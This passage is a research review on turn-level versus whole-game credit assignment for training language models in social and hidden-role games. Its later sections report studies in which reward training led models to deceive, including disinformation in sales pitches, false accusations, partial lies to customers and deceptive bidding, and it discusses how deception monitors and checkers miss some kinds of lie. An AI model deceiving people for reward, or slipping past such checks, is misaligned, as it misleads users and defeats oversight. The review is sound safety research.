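In Among Us, a program can check beliefs against a hidden fact. Many conversations have no such fact, and sometimes the only score is a judge's rating of the whole conversation. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to work out which messages contributed to that rating. It uses conversations from Sotopia, the set of social conversations with private goals on which iStar was tested.

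After a conversation ends, GPT-4o reads all of it and gives each of the player's messages a weight between 0 and 1. The message's score is this weight times the rating *G* for how well the player achieved its goal:

Score = *G* × weight

If *G* is 8, messages with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 score 8, 4 and 0. A second model then learns to predict these scores from the conversation up to and including each message, so it can score new messages during training before the conversation ends.

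Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three others on 14 difficult scenarios. They first trained every model to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. Goal scores ran from 0 to 10.

| How messages share the rating | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, no further training | 6.76 |
| Every message gets the full rating | 5.61 |
| One chosen message gets the full rating | 6.64 |
| Messages get shares that add up to the rating | 6.74 |
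| Each message gets its own weight from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |

Copying the rating onto every message, which is equivalent to using one label for the whole game, made the model worse than before this training. Only weighting each message separately improved on imitation. Adding scores for building the relationship and seeking information raised the goal score further, to 7.81.

Yu and colleagues found that different language models gave similar scores to the same messages, with correlations above 0.7. The full method reached only 6.69 when the labelling model saw just the conversation so far, so seeing how the other person responded was important. The improvement also held with five conversation partners and five judge models. Human raters also preferred the trained model to one trained with an earlier method, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4o did. People gave the two models goal scores of 5.89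 and 5.41, while GPT-4o gave them 7.81 and 6.84.

These checks are good evidence that the labels are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Even human agreement with a label would show only that it is plausible, whereas replaying the conversation with a different message would test whether the message made a difference. Hindsight can also bias the labels, because a model that knows a conversation went well may give too much credit to whatever came before the success.

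Multiplying each message's weight by the conversation's rating brings back some of the problems of whole-game labels. An excellent message in a conversation rated 3 can score at most 3, while a mediocre one with a weight of 0.5 scores 4.5 in a conversation rated 9. The weights also can't be negative, so a message that damaged the player's chances scores no lower than one that did nothing.

### Rewarding reading and influence instead of wins

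In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) leave winning out of the main reward and use it as a test. They first trained one player on wins and losses alone in six hidden-role games, with erratic results. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38.

An experiment in Avalon helps to explain why. In this game, good players try to complete missions that hidden evil players try to sabotage. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side completes enough missions, the evil side's Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. When the researchers trained one role at a time on wins and losses, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its result depends heavily on a single guess, so the outcome is strong evidence of how good that guess was. The trained Assassin also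 wrote much shorter messages and often simply agreed with the others until the end.

For the other roles, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues defined two skills that a program can score during the game:

- Social reading is the ability to infer hidden facts from what others say and do. At selected points, the player states its beliefs privately, and the program compares them with the truth. If players 3 and 5 are the werewolves and the player suspects 3 and 6, half its suspicions are right and it has found half the werewolves, so it scores 0.5.
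- Social influence is the ability to change what others do. The player states what it wants to achieve, such as a vote against player 3, and the program checks whether the others' later decisions move that way.

The reward for a full game is a weighted sum:

*R* = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × useful events − penalties

Useful events include voting out an opponent and protecting a teammate. Penalties apply to badly formatted answers and to illegally revealing secret information. One model controlled every player on a side, and each player saw only what its role allowed.

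| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon | Near 0 | About 0.65–0.75 |
| Werewolf, six players | About 0.25 | Nearly 1.0 |
| Werewolf, nine players | About 0.10 | About 0.95–1.00 |

Playing as the villagers, the nine-player model also won between 72 and 96 of 100 games against each of nine different models playing the werewolves.

Raters who didn't know which model had played gave its games an average of 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the original model's games. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but one of its checks treats a Qwen model as an evaluator, so a language model may have provided some of the ratings.

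The rise in win rates is strong evidence that this reward can teach a team to win, but it doesn't show how much reading and influence contributed. Voting out werewolves, which is how villagers win, also earns reward as a useful event. The paper reports that rewarding wins directly was unstable in preliminary runs, but its detailed results for that reward come from training a single player, not a whole side. The method also doesn't solve the credit problem for individual messages, because it combines the scores from a game into one number and applies that number to every turn, good or bad.

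### Can beliefs improve while the team's chances get worse?

A common objection to all these rewards is that changing beliefs is only a substitute for winning. Even when a survey measures beliefs perfectly, the reward and the chance of winning can move in opposite directions. Suppose three crewmates are about to vote, and at least two must name the impostor to eject it. Two of them will each name the impostor with probability 0.6, and the third is sure that someone else is guilty. The chance of ejecting the impostor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An exaggerated accusation convinces the first crewmate completely but makes the second doubtful, so their probabilities become 1.0 and 0.3. The total belief rises from 1.2 to 1.3, which earns the speaker a reward of 0.1, but the chance of ejecting the impostor falls to 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30.

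Merlin faces a different conflict in Avalon, because openly naming the evil players would bring everyone's beliefs closer to the truth but also show the Assassin whom to kill. In the Avalon experiment by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, the influence score approached its maximum of 1.0, but the trained side still lost about 25 to 35 per cent of its games. The paper doesn't report how many of these losses the Assassin caused.

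Influence can also do harm if the speaker is wrong. Before any training, the same researchers tested prompts that told villagers in Werewolf to plan their influence on others, to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, or to do both. With Qwen3-4B, the influence prompt alone cut the win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, while both prompts together raised it to 34 per cent. The other four models did better with the influence prompt alone than with neither prompt, so planning influence without writing down beliefs about roles is risky but not always harmful. Sarkar and colleagues reward only shifts in belief towards the true impostor, which does not reward successful false accusations but also does not stop crewmates from inventing evidence against the right person.

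Teams can also develop habits that work only among themselves. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. They won nearly every game this way in the first round of training, but the habit would fail against an impostor who knew about it or with a teammate who didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used one model for the whole side, so their high influence scores could partly reflect copies of the model following one another. They tested the model against new opponents but not with new teammates.

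However, several experiments found that influence and winning improved together. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models to protect a werewolf in One Night Werewolf by drawing votes towards another player. All five models got better at this, and each model's side won more often. The two that improved most at steering votes also had the largest gains in wins. The link is easier to find here because keeping votes off the werewolf is almost the same as winning. The Stackelberg Speaker used a reward much less directly tied to winning, but adding the refiner still raised the overall win rate in all six comparisons. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also tested the refiner with 16 volunteers, who each played five games of Werewolf with six AI agents. The best agent won 44.1 per cent of its games with the refiner and 41.3 per cent without it, a difference too small to settle whether the refiner helped.

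Votes are a closer substitute for winning than stated beliefs are, and MaKTO, the Werewolf system mentioned earlier, uses them to judge speeches. But a vote can't show which of several speeches changed a player's mind unless the players also vote beforehand. In another Avalon experiment, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained player's message. All five models learned to move the second vote in the intended direction.

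Replaying the game after each of two messages would show which one helps the team more, but detecting the fall from 0.36 to 0.30 in the example would take about 490 playouts per message for the difference to reach two standard errors. Surveying three crewmates before and after the message takes only six answers, but in this case it gives the wrong sign for the message's effect.

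## Do turn-level labels train better players than whole-game labels?

The most direct comparison comes from the hidden-role game Werewolf. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one 14-billion-parameter model on labels for individual turns and another on labels copied from the result of the game. The model trained on turn-level labels won more often, but the two sets of labels also differed in other ways, so how they divided the credit may not explain the whole gain.

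Their game has three werewolves and six villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. Three of the villagers have special roles. The Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, the Guard protects one player from attack, and the Witch has one antidote, which saves a victim, and one poison, which kills a player. Each day the survivors speak in turn and vote someone out. The village wins if it eliminates all the werewolves. The werewolves win if they eliminate all the ordinary villagers or all those with special roles.

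MaKTO starts with a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on strategy guides and 331 games in which 17 experienced players wrote down their reasoning. This model then played games with a varied pool of other models. Ye and colleagues, who developed the method, marked 12,000 turns from these games as desirable and 8,000 as unacceptable, and trained the model on them with KTO.

### Three ways to mark a turn

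MaKTO marks different kinds of turn in different ways:

- Expert rules cover night actions and votes. Saving the victim on the first night is desirable for the Witch, and poisoning a villager from the second day on is unacceptable. A villager's vote is unacceptable if it helps to eliminate another villager or goes against the true Seer.
- The day's votes determine the marks for speeches. A werewolf's speech is desirable if the werewolf survives the vote, and a villager's if nobody votes for them. A speech is unacceptable if its speaker is voted out.
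- A strong language model, such as GPT-4o, checks speeches against the facts of the game and marks those that contradict them as unacceptable.

One of the paper's sample games shows how these marks differ from whole-game labels. The trained 72-billion-parameter model played all six villagers against three human werewolves. On the first night the werewolves attacked one of their own, Player 7, and the Witch saved him with her antidote. The next day Player 7 claimed to be the Seer. Three villagers believed him and joined the werewolves in voting out the real Seer, but the village still won. Whole-game labels would therefore mark those three votes as good, while MaKTO's rules would mark them as unacceptable.

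The Witch's save would still count as desirable even though it rescued a werewolf, which is reasonable because she couldn't have known whom she was saving. The rule for the Seer accounts for luck less well. Finding a werewolf counts as desirable, but on the first night the Seer has no evidence and finds one with probability 3/8, however well she plays.

The marks for speeches are cruder. Player 9 noticed a slip in the false Seer's story and argued correctly that he was a werewolf, while Player 6 said little and committed to nothing. Neither received any votes, so the voting rule would mark both speeches as desirable. It would mark the real Seer's speech as unacceptable. That seems fair here, because the others distrusted the speech for being only a few words long. But the Seer spoke first. The vote also depended on how well Player 7 lied afterwards, and a player who speaks well can still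 be voted out if someone else is more convincing.

### The result of the comparison

For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a second model on whole-game labels, marking turns from won games as desirable and turns from lost games as unacceptable. They tested it against GPT-4o and a mixed agent, which combines a language model with a separately trained policy for decisions. The three versions of the 14-billion-parameter model also played one another.

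| Opponent | Starting model | Whole-game labels | Turn-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| Mixed agent | 42% | 37% | 45% |
| Starting model | – | 47% | 52% |
| Model with whole-game labels | 54% | – | 58% |
| Model with turn-level labels | 48% | 44% | – |
| Reported average | 49.6% | 45.8% | 54.5% |

The model trained on whole-game labels did no better than the one it started from. Ye and colleagues conclude that training on these labels reinforces poor actions from won games and penalises good ones from lost games. This is consistent with the earlier proof that imitating wins can improve a player, because that proof assumes the player imitates only its own successes and reproduces them exactly. Here the training also penalised turns from lost games, and each game's result depended on a changing set of teammates and opponents.

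### How much of the gap could be chance?

The paper doesn't report how many games each pairing in this comparison had. The new pairings probably had 100 each, because the results among GPT-4o, the mixed agent and the starting model are identical to those in the main tournament, where each pairing had 100 games. If so, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each win rate and about 7 for the difference between two models' win rates against the same opponent.

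None of the individual gaps is convincing at that sample size. The model with turn-level labels did 8 points better against GPT-4o, 8 points better against the mixed agent and 5 points better against the starting model. Averaging over these three opponents gives 53.3 per cent against 46.3, a gap of 7 points with a standard error of 4. In direct games, its 58 per cent is 1.6 standard errors above an even score. The two results come from different games, and together they are about 2.3 standard errors from no difference, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. (The direct results of 58 and 44 per cent add up to 102, which is more than rounding can explain, so the true margin may be slightly smaller.)

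It is less clear that turn-level labels improved the model. Against GPT-4o and the mixed agent, the model trained on turn-level labels averaged 5 points more than the starting model, and the model trained on whole-game labels averaged 3 points less. Both differences have a standard error of about 5 points. So the gap between the two trained models comes partly from an apparent loss under whole-game labels. The 72-billion-parameter version of MaKTO beat its own starting model in 58 per cent of games, but the paper doesn't include a version of that size trained on whole-game labels.

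These calculations also leave out differences between training runs. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained the same model four times to steer votes in One Night Werewolf, the share of votes that went to its chosen target rose by 7 points in one run and by 26 in another. Ye and colleagues report only one trained model for each kind of label, so part of the gap could be due to chance differences between runs.

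### What the expert rules added

If the gap is real, it would show that MaKTO's marks are better than whole-game labels, but not that they are better because they divide the credit more accurately. The rules for assigning marks contain expert advice about Werewolf that the game's result does not. They also use the players' true roles, so a vote can be marked correctly even if it can't be judged from the game's result.

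The large model's behaviour shows that it learned this advice. In 50 games against GPT-4o as the werewolves, its Witch saved the victim on the first night every time, up from 58 per cent before KTO. Its villagers voted for a werewolf 73 per cent of the time, up from 66, and abstained half as often. The rules directly reward all three behaviours. Telling the Witch in the starting model's prompt to use the antidote on the first night might have raised her first-night saves about as much.

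The two models may also have learned from different turns, because MaKTO can leave out a turn that no rule covers, while a whole-game label applies to every turn. In another comparison, Ye and colleagues gave both methods 20,000 samples for fairness, but they don't say whether they did so here. They weighted desirable turns at 0.7 and unacceptable ones at 1.0, which nearly balances 12,000 desirable turns against 8,000 unacceptable ones. If the whole-game labels had a different split, the same weights could give either the good or the bad labels more influence on training.

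Two of their other experiments show that turn-level marks are not enough by themselves. When they took the marked turns from the annotated human games instead of from games the model had played, the 14-billion-parameter model won 37 per cent of games on average, compared with 53 per cent for MaKTO and 50 per cent for the starting model in the same test. The 16-point gap between this model and MaKTO is larger than the gap between the two kinds of label. They also trained the large model to imitate only the desirable turns from the annotated games. It won 48 per cent on average, no better than the starting model's 50, although selecting those turns also left less data to learn from.

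The variety of opponents also mattered. A model that collected its marked turns by playing only against itself beat the starting model in 62 per cent of games. But it won 44 per cent of its games against GPT-4o, compared with 56 per cent for the starting model.

### A near tie in word games

*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to compare the two approaches on cooperative word games such as Taboo and Wordle. Both sets of preference pairs came from the same pool of recorded games played by many models. Each whole-game pair matched a successful game with an unsuccessful one that had the same starting prompt. Each turn-level pair matched a turn from a successful game with a different turn that followed exactly the same history.

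They first trained Llama models to imitate successful games and then applied DPO. The scores below combine the share of games finished without breaking the rules and the quality of play in those games.

| Model and test games | Before DPO | Whole-game pairs | Turn-level pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, training games | 40.1 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, new games | 22.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
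| 70 billion parameters, training games | 53.6 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| 70 billion parameters, new games | 54.4 | 45.5 | 50.7 |

Turn-level pairs did slightly better than whole-game pairs in every row, but both made the model worse than it was before DPO. The small lead is hard to interpret because there were about 88,000 turn-level pairs and only 10,000 whole-game pairs. On the training games, the lead came from following the rules more often. The smaller model completed 72 per cent of these games with turn-level pairs and 64 per cent with whole-game pairs, but its quality of play was lower with turn-level pairs, at 46 compared with 51.

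This is a weak test of turn-level credit, because the turn labels still came from the game results. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every turn of a successful game was good, which may be false if the players had to correct a misunderstanding. The two responses in each pair share a prompt, as DPO requires, but a lucky turn in a successful game still becomes the chosen response.

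Training on final scores alone gave better results on unfamiliar games. Horst and colleagues had the original 8-billion-parameter model play each game eight times and trained it with GRPO on the scores of the complete games. Its score on unfamiliar games rose from 24.6 to 33.9, well above both DPO versions, but on the training games it reached only 24.9, below both. The result shows that whole-game scores can produce a large improvement, but not that they are better labels, because the model learned from new games it played itself instead of a fixed collection.

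### Other comparisons, and a result in the opposite direction

The experiment by Yu and colleagues on social conversations gives stronger support to turn-level labels, because it changed only how the rating was divided among messages. But GPT-4o chose the weight for each message, so its knowledge of good conversation may have helped, as the experts' knowledge did in MaKTO. SWEET-RL's lead over whole-conversation DPO also depended on a reference solution. Methods without outside knowledge have produced less consistent gains. Yuan and colleagues, for example, got mixed results in tic-tac-toe, where the turn-level scores couldn't identify good moves.

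Whole-game rewards can also work well when the result depends mainly on one decision, as it does for the Assassin in Avalon. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found that training on wins and losses raised the average reward in Avalon from about 0.23 to 0.39, even without fixing the role. They did not train a comparable player on turn-level labels.

Whole-run credit did better in *ZeroVLN* (2026), which trains a model to navigate to a goal using images. With the same rewards, the model succeeded more often and took more efficient paths when every step received the same credit for the complete run than when each round was scored separately. Round-level scoring made the model pass through the goal more often, but it then failed to complete the task more often. The paper's explanation is that round-level credit can reinforce a decision that reaches the goal even if later actions lead to failure.

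That is not a fault in itself, since S is still the better opening in the example game even when a blunder follows it. The scores become a problem if they reward reaching the goal more than finishing the task, because the model then trains for the wrong objective. In that case, a cruder label that measures whether the task was finished can be better than the detailed scores.

In *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a study of language models on long tasks, giving more weight to step-level scores made the model learn faster at first, but its final performance was slightly lower. This trade-off could also explain some of the mixed results. The paper suggests that step-level scores are less noisy than the final result but biased. *DVM* (2025), which presents another Werewolf agent, adds a reward for the whole chain of decisions in a game, out of concern that rewards for single steps miss long-term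 strategy.

### A cleaner experiment

A fair test would start every version from the same model and use the same recorded games, the same training algorithm and the same number of marked turns. For Werewolf, five versions would separate the explanations:

| Version | Turns used | How each turn is marked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-game labels | Random sample of all turns | Win or loss |
| Whole-game labels with a baseline | The same random sample | Result compared with the average for that role and those players |
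| Selection only | Turns that the expert rules can judge | Win or loss |
| Expert rules | The same turns as for selection only | Expert rules |
| Replays | The same turns again | Average result compared with that of another action |

If the version with expert rules beat the one with selection only, the improvement would come from the marks, because both versions learn from the same turns. If replays did as well as the rules, the gain would not depend on expert advice. The researchers should also test the starting model with the rules in its prompt to see how much of the benefit requires training.

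Replaying 20,000 turns, with eight playouts for each of two actions, would take 320,000 playouts. A random sample of 500 turns would take only 8,000, and could show how often the expert rules and the voting results agree with the measured effect of a turn. But eight playouts per action are too few to judge a single turn reliably, so the sample would be more useful for estimating average agreement than for identifying individual mistakes.

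The final comparison also needs more games. If two models differ by 8 points against the same opponents, each has to play about 310 games for the gap to reach two standard errors. For a difference of 5 points, each has to play about 800. Each version also needs several training runs. Some opponents should be models that did not appear in the training games. GPT-4o was in both MaKTO's training pool and its tests.

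The researchers should repeat the test with different amounts of data. In the example game, whole-game labels from eight games with each opening would rank R above S 18 per cent of the time. With 50 games of each, that falls to about 4 per cent. Perfect turn-level labels would always rank S higher, so their advantage is large in a small data set and almost disappears in a large one. If the gap in Werewolf also shrank as the data grew, the problem with whole-game labels would be noise, which more games could make up for. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would have to be something that more games don't fix, such as results that depend on which teammates a player had.

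## Does better credit assignment keep a model from learning harmful moves?

Accurate credit stops a model from learning moves that only seemed to help. It doesn't stop the model from learning harmful moves that really did help, because the score measures a turn's effect on the result and nothing else. The bad turns in a won game fall into three kinds:

| Kind of bad turn | Example | Exact advantage | Effect of accurate credit |
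|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the chance of winning | The rash opening R | −0.08 | Less likely |
| Made no difference | An insult that the opponent ignores | 0 | No change |
| Raised the chance of winning by unacceptable means | A lie that the rules forbid | +0.16 | More likely |

Whether a move is acceptable depends on the setting. A werewolf who claims to be a villager is playing the game properly, but a sales agent who invents a product feature is cheating the customer.

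### A lie worth +0.16

Suppose the player has a third option at turn 1 of the example game, telling the opponent a lie that the rules forbid. The opponent always believes it, and this always leads to the good position, which is worth 0.70. The start is worth 0.54 as long as the player almost never lies, so the advantage of the lie is 0.70 − 0.54 = +0.16, twice that of S.

A better method can't correct this score, and more playouts would only confirm it, because the lie does raise the chance of winning by 0.16. Better credit assignment can even teach a harmful move faster. Whole-game labels mark the lie as bad in the 30 per cent of games that the player still loses, while exact turn-level labels mark it as good every time. With whole-game results, the lie's lead over S (0.70 against 0.62) would need about 280 games with each opening to reach two standard errors, but exact advantages rank the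 lie first immediately.

### Winning customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on competitive success teaches this kind of conduct. Their models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, politicians or stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, using a different persona for each. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most readers preferred and discarded the other.

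This is success conditioning on whole messages, so every sentence of a winning message got the same credit. A second version also trained the model to predict the readers' comments, in the hope that it would learn which parts of a message worked. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for five faults:

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on comments |
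|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen3-8B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresenting a product | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen3-8B | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Populist rhetoric | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
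| Disinformation in posts | Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The faults became more common in nine of the ten rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's social media posts. Many of the increases are small. The percentages are consistent with one message per item, which would mean that Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 messages to about 15. That could be chance. Its disinformation in posts rose from 17 messages to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. The abstract reports this as 188.6 per cent more disinformation. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from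 two different versions of the Llama model.

The trained models were somewhat more persuasive. Qwen won up to 57.5 per cent of contests between posts against its untrained version, and Llama won up to 56.3 per cent of contests between sales pitches against its own. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the false claims may not have made the pitches more persuasive. Qwen's misrepresentations increased by more than half after training on winners, yet it won only 50.1 per cent of its sales contests. Fine-tuning may therefore have caused some of the faults regardless of what readers preferred. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show how many.

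El and Zou came closest to crediting parts of a message when they trained models on the readers' comments, but this didn't make the models more honest. In six rows the faults were more common than with training on winners alone, and in three they were less common.

### What hidden-role games teach

Hidden-role games reward deception by design. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained on results alone, a hidden player could earn the full reward by misleading the group. Ye and colleagues judged how well MaKTO played as werewolves by counting its opponents' mistakes, such as how often the Witch poisoned a villager.

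*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model learns from such a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other games in which a hidden side tries to avoid discovery. The model first imitated turns from 292 games won by stronger models. They then trained it with GRPO on wins and losses, which gave all of its turns in a game the same advantage.

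After 240 updates, the hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 40 per cent of their speeches, up from 22 per cent after imitation. Over the same period, the share of their speeches containing a statement they knew to be false fell from 13 to 7 per cent. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but they can't easily refute an accusation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches. The researchers checked a sample and agreed with all 16 labels for false accusations and white lies.

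The same reward made players on the other side more open. After 180 updates, Seers in Werewolf announced an inspection result in 63 per cent of their speeches, up from 35 per cent. The model learned to mislead or share information depending on which helped its role win.

### Does permitted deception spread?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to deceive in a game will also deceive outside it. The model might learn to mislead people whenever this helps it achieve its goal, and so mislead customers too. Or it might learn only how to play a werewolf, in which case an ordinary conversation would not trigger the behaviour. El and Zou cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues that supports the first possibility. In that work, models fine-tuned on narrow, unsafe data became harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects, although the data didn't come from games.

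He and colleagues tested their model on AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide a problem, such as a faulty zip on a product. The results from 290 dialogues give some support to both sides:

| Answer | Before training | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
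| Outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods became less common at every stage, so the games did not teach the model to tell more of them. But after imitation, partial lies, which conceal or equivocate, replaced them, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. This shift resembles the one in the games from statements that others can disprove to statements they can't, and it is the most direct evidence that something learned in the games carried over. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not test a similar model trained on games without deception.

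Some of the skill was specific to the training opponent. The hidden side's win rate against that opponent, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 52 per cent after imitation to 74 per cent after 180 updates, but its win rate against a new opponent stayed at 37.5 per cent.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer between competitive tasks. Two agents bid for a contract, and the client who chose between them could not check their claims. After a session, an agent reviewed the transcript and rewrote its instructions, so it learned from whole sessions without changes to the model's parameters. When the instructions did not mention deception, the share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and its win rate from 6 to 48 per cent. With all six models, agents without permission to deceive ended up deceiving almost as often as agents with permission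 had at the start.

The researchers then tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies that encouraged deception, while Qwen won 67 per cent with a strategy that encouraged honesty. But every new scenario was another contest for a client who couldn't check the claims, so we can't tell from this result how the agents would behave where nobody rewards deception.

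The strongest evidence against easy transfer comes from customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which an agent knows that a customer is owed something, such as a refund, but has a business reason to deny it. Training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase lying, while training on honest answers reduced it. Training on conversations graded for deception made the lies more successful but not clearly more frequent. The experiments used little data and few models, so they could have missed increases as small as most of those El and Zou found.

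Honesty training can also carry over to games. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B in a game that rewarded deception. After general training to prefer honest answers, the model deceived the other players in only 6 per cent of games.

### A penalty or a veto before pairing

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any turn that a checker flags as a lie, before forming preference pairs. With a penalty of 0.20, the lie in the example game scores −0.04, so S scores higher. But a lie can still score well if it raises the chance of winning by much more than the penalty. A lie that raised it by 0.50 would score +0.30.

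A veto avoids this by never allowing a flagged turn to be the chosen response, however much it helped. The turn can still serve as the rejected response to an honest one, or as an undesirable example in KTO. But false alarms do more damage under a veto, because an honest move that the checker flags by mistake can no longer be chosen.

Both remedies depend on how many lies the checker catches. If it catches half of them, a penalty of 0.20 lowers the lie's average score to +0.06, below the +0.08 for S. But DPO learns no preference between S and the lie, because S is chosen only in the half of the pairs where the checker catches the lie. A larger penalty doesn't help, because a pair records only which of the two scored higher. If the checker always misses one kind of lie, that kind is chosen every time, and training teaches the model to use it.

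*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds a monitor as a second player. The monitor earns a reward for each valid claim that the agent deceived, and a fixed verifier decides which claims are valid. The agent receives

Payoff = observed reward − λ × verified deception

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to remove any gain from deception. This gives the monitor an incentive to look for new kinds of lie, but the verifier still has to recognise them. The penalty applies to the whole run. If training copies it onto every turn, an accurate move made after the lie is penalised too, so the penalty also needs good credit assignment.

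### Keeping the rest of the game

Another option is to exclude the lie and train on the other turns. If the player lies at turn 1 and then chooses A in the good position, A keeps its advantage of +0.20. This saves useful data but doesn't discourage the lie, so the model may go on lying as often as before.

Credit for the lie can also move to an earlier turn. Suppose the player must ask a harmless question before lying, and always lies after asking it. The position after the question is then already worth 0.70, because the lie always follows. The question gets the advantage of +0.16 and the lie gets zero, so excluding the lie removes none of the credit.

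We can fix this by subtracting the penalty from the outcomes used to estimate the values. With a penalty of 0.20, the position after the question is worth 0.50, and asking it has an advantage of −0.04. If the player later stops lying, the value of the question will again depend on honest play. Later turns also need checking, since a message that repeats the lie or builds on it can have a positive advantage.

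### Checking what a message says

A consistency check compares each statement with what the speaker knew. KnownLieBench first asks the agent a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed, which helps to separate lies from honest mistakes. After the conversation, a judge model looks for false claims and must quote the agent's exact words for each one. In a game, a program could privately ask the player the same kind of question before each message. MaKTO's fact check is less suitable because it looks for contradictions with the events of the game rather than with the speaker's beliefs.

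*WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, collects labels for each statement from the speaker and the other players. Speakers' own labels become less reliable if training rewards deception. In the bidding experiment, agents recognised all of their own deceptive sessions under neutral instructions. After developing strategies that encouraged deception, Gemini recognised 67 per cent of theirs and Qwen 70 per cent.

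Checking whether each statement is true also misses deception that contains no false statement. A seller might say "another buyer called this morning" when that buyer had called to withdraw. One of El and Zou's models described a sports watch case as made from "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be false.

*Four Bridges* shows how common such deception can be. Four agents choose between three rooms with food and a dangerous one where they lose a point. Only one agent knows which room is dangerous. Food is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. Casey and colleagues tested eight leading models in 392 games and classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73 per cent of them. Only one game fell into the category for false statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge. In most of the other deceptive games, the agent suggested the dangerous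 room to someone else, or kept quiet while another agent planned to enter it. Those suggestions could deceive without a false statement, though some may have included one.

We can catch misleading truths by measuring what the listener believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a score, belief misalignment, for how far a speaker's messages move the listener's beliefs away from the truth. If a seller's remark raises the buyer's belief in a rival offer from 0.3 to 0.8, and no such offer exists, the remark scores as deceptive even though every word is true. Sarkar and colleagues survey beliefs in a similar way, but to reward crewmates for moving listeners' beliefs towards the truth.

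This score has the opposite weakness. It can penalise an honest speaker whom the listener misunderstood, and it depends on an accurate record of the listener's beliefs. It also counts every successful bluff, so a game that permits bluffing needs a separate rule for which false beliefs are acceptable.

### Making the lie lose

We can also change the game so that the harmful move no longer helps. Suppose the opponent can check the player's claim, and a player caught lying forfeits the game. If the opponent exposes the lie with probability *p*, the lie wins with probability 0.70 × (1 − *p*). S becomes the better opening once *p* reaches about 12 per cent, and the lie's advantage turns negative at about 23 per cent. Above that point, accurate credit discourages the lie without a separate penalty.

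Small changes to the rules can affect even models that have had no training on the game. In *Four Bridges*, the other agents don't normally know that anyone has private information. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the dangerous room, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. In the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next action, and 65 per cent of the announcements were false when the rules permitted lying. When the rules prohibited lying but set no penalty for it, 44 per cent were still false.

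The risk of being caught may also have little effect on a model until it trains under that risk. In KnownLieBench, suspicious customers caught far more lies than trusting ones did, but the agents lied about equally often to both.

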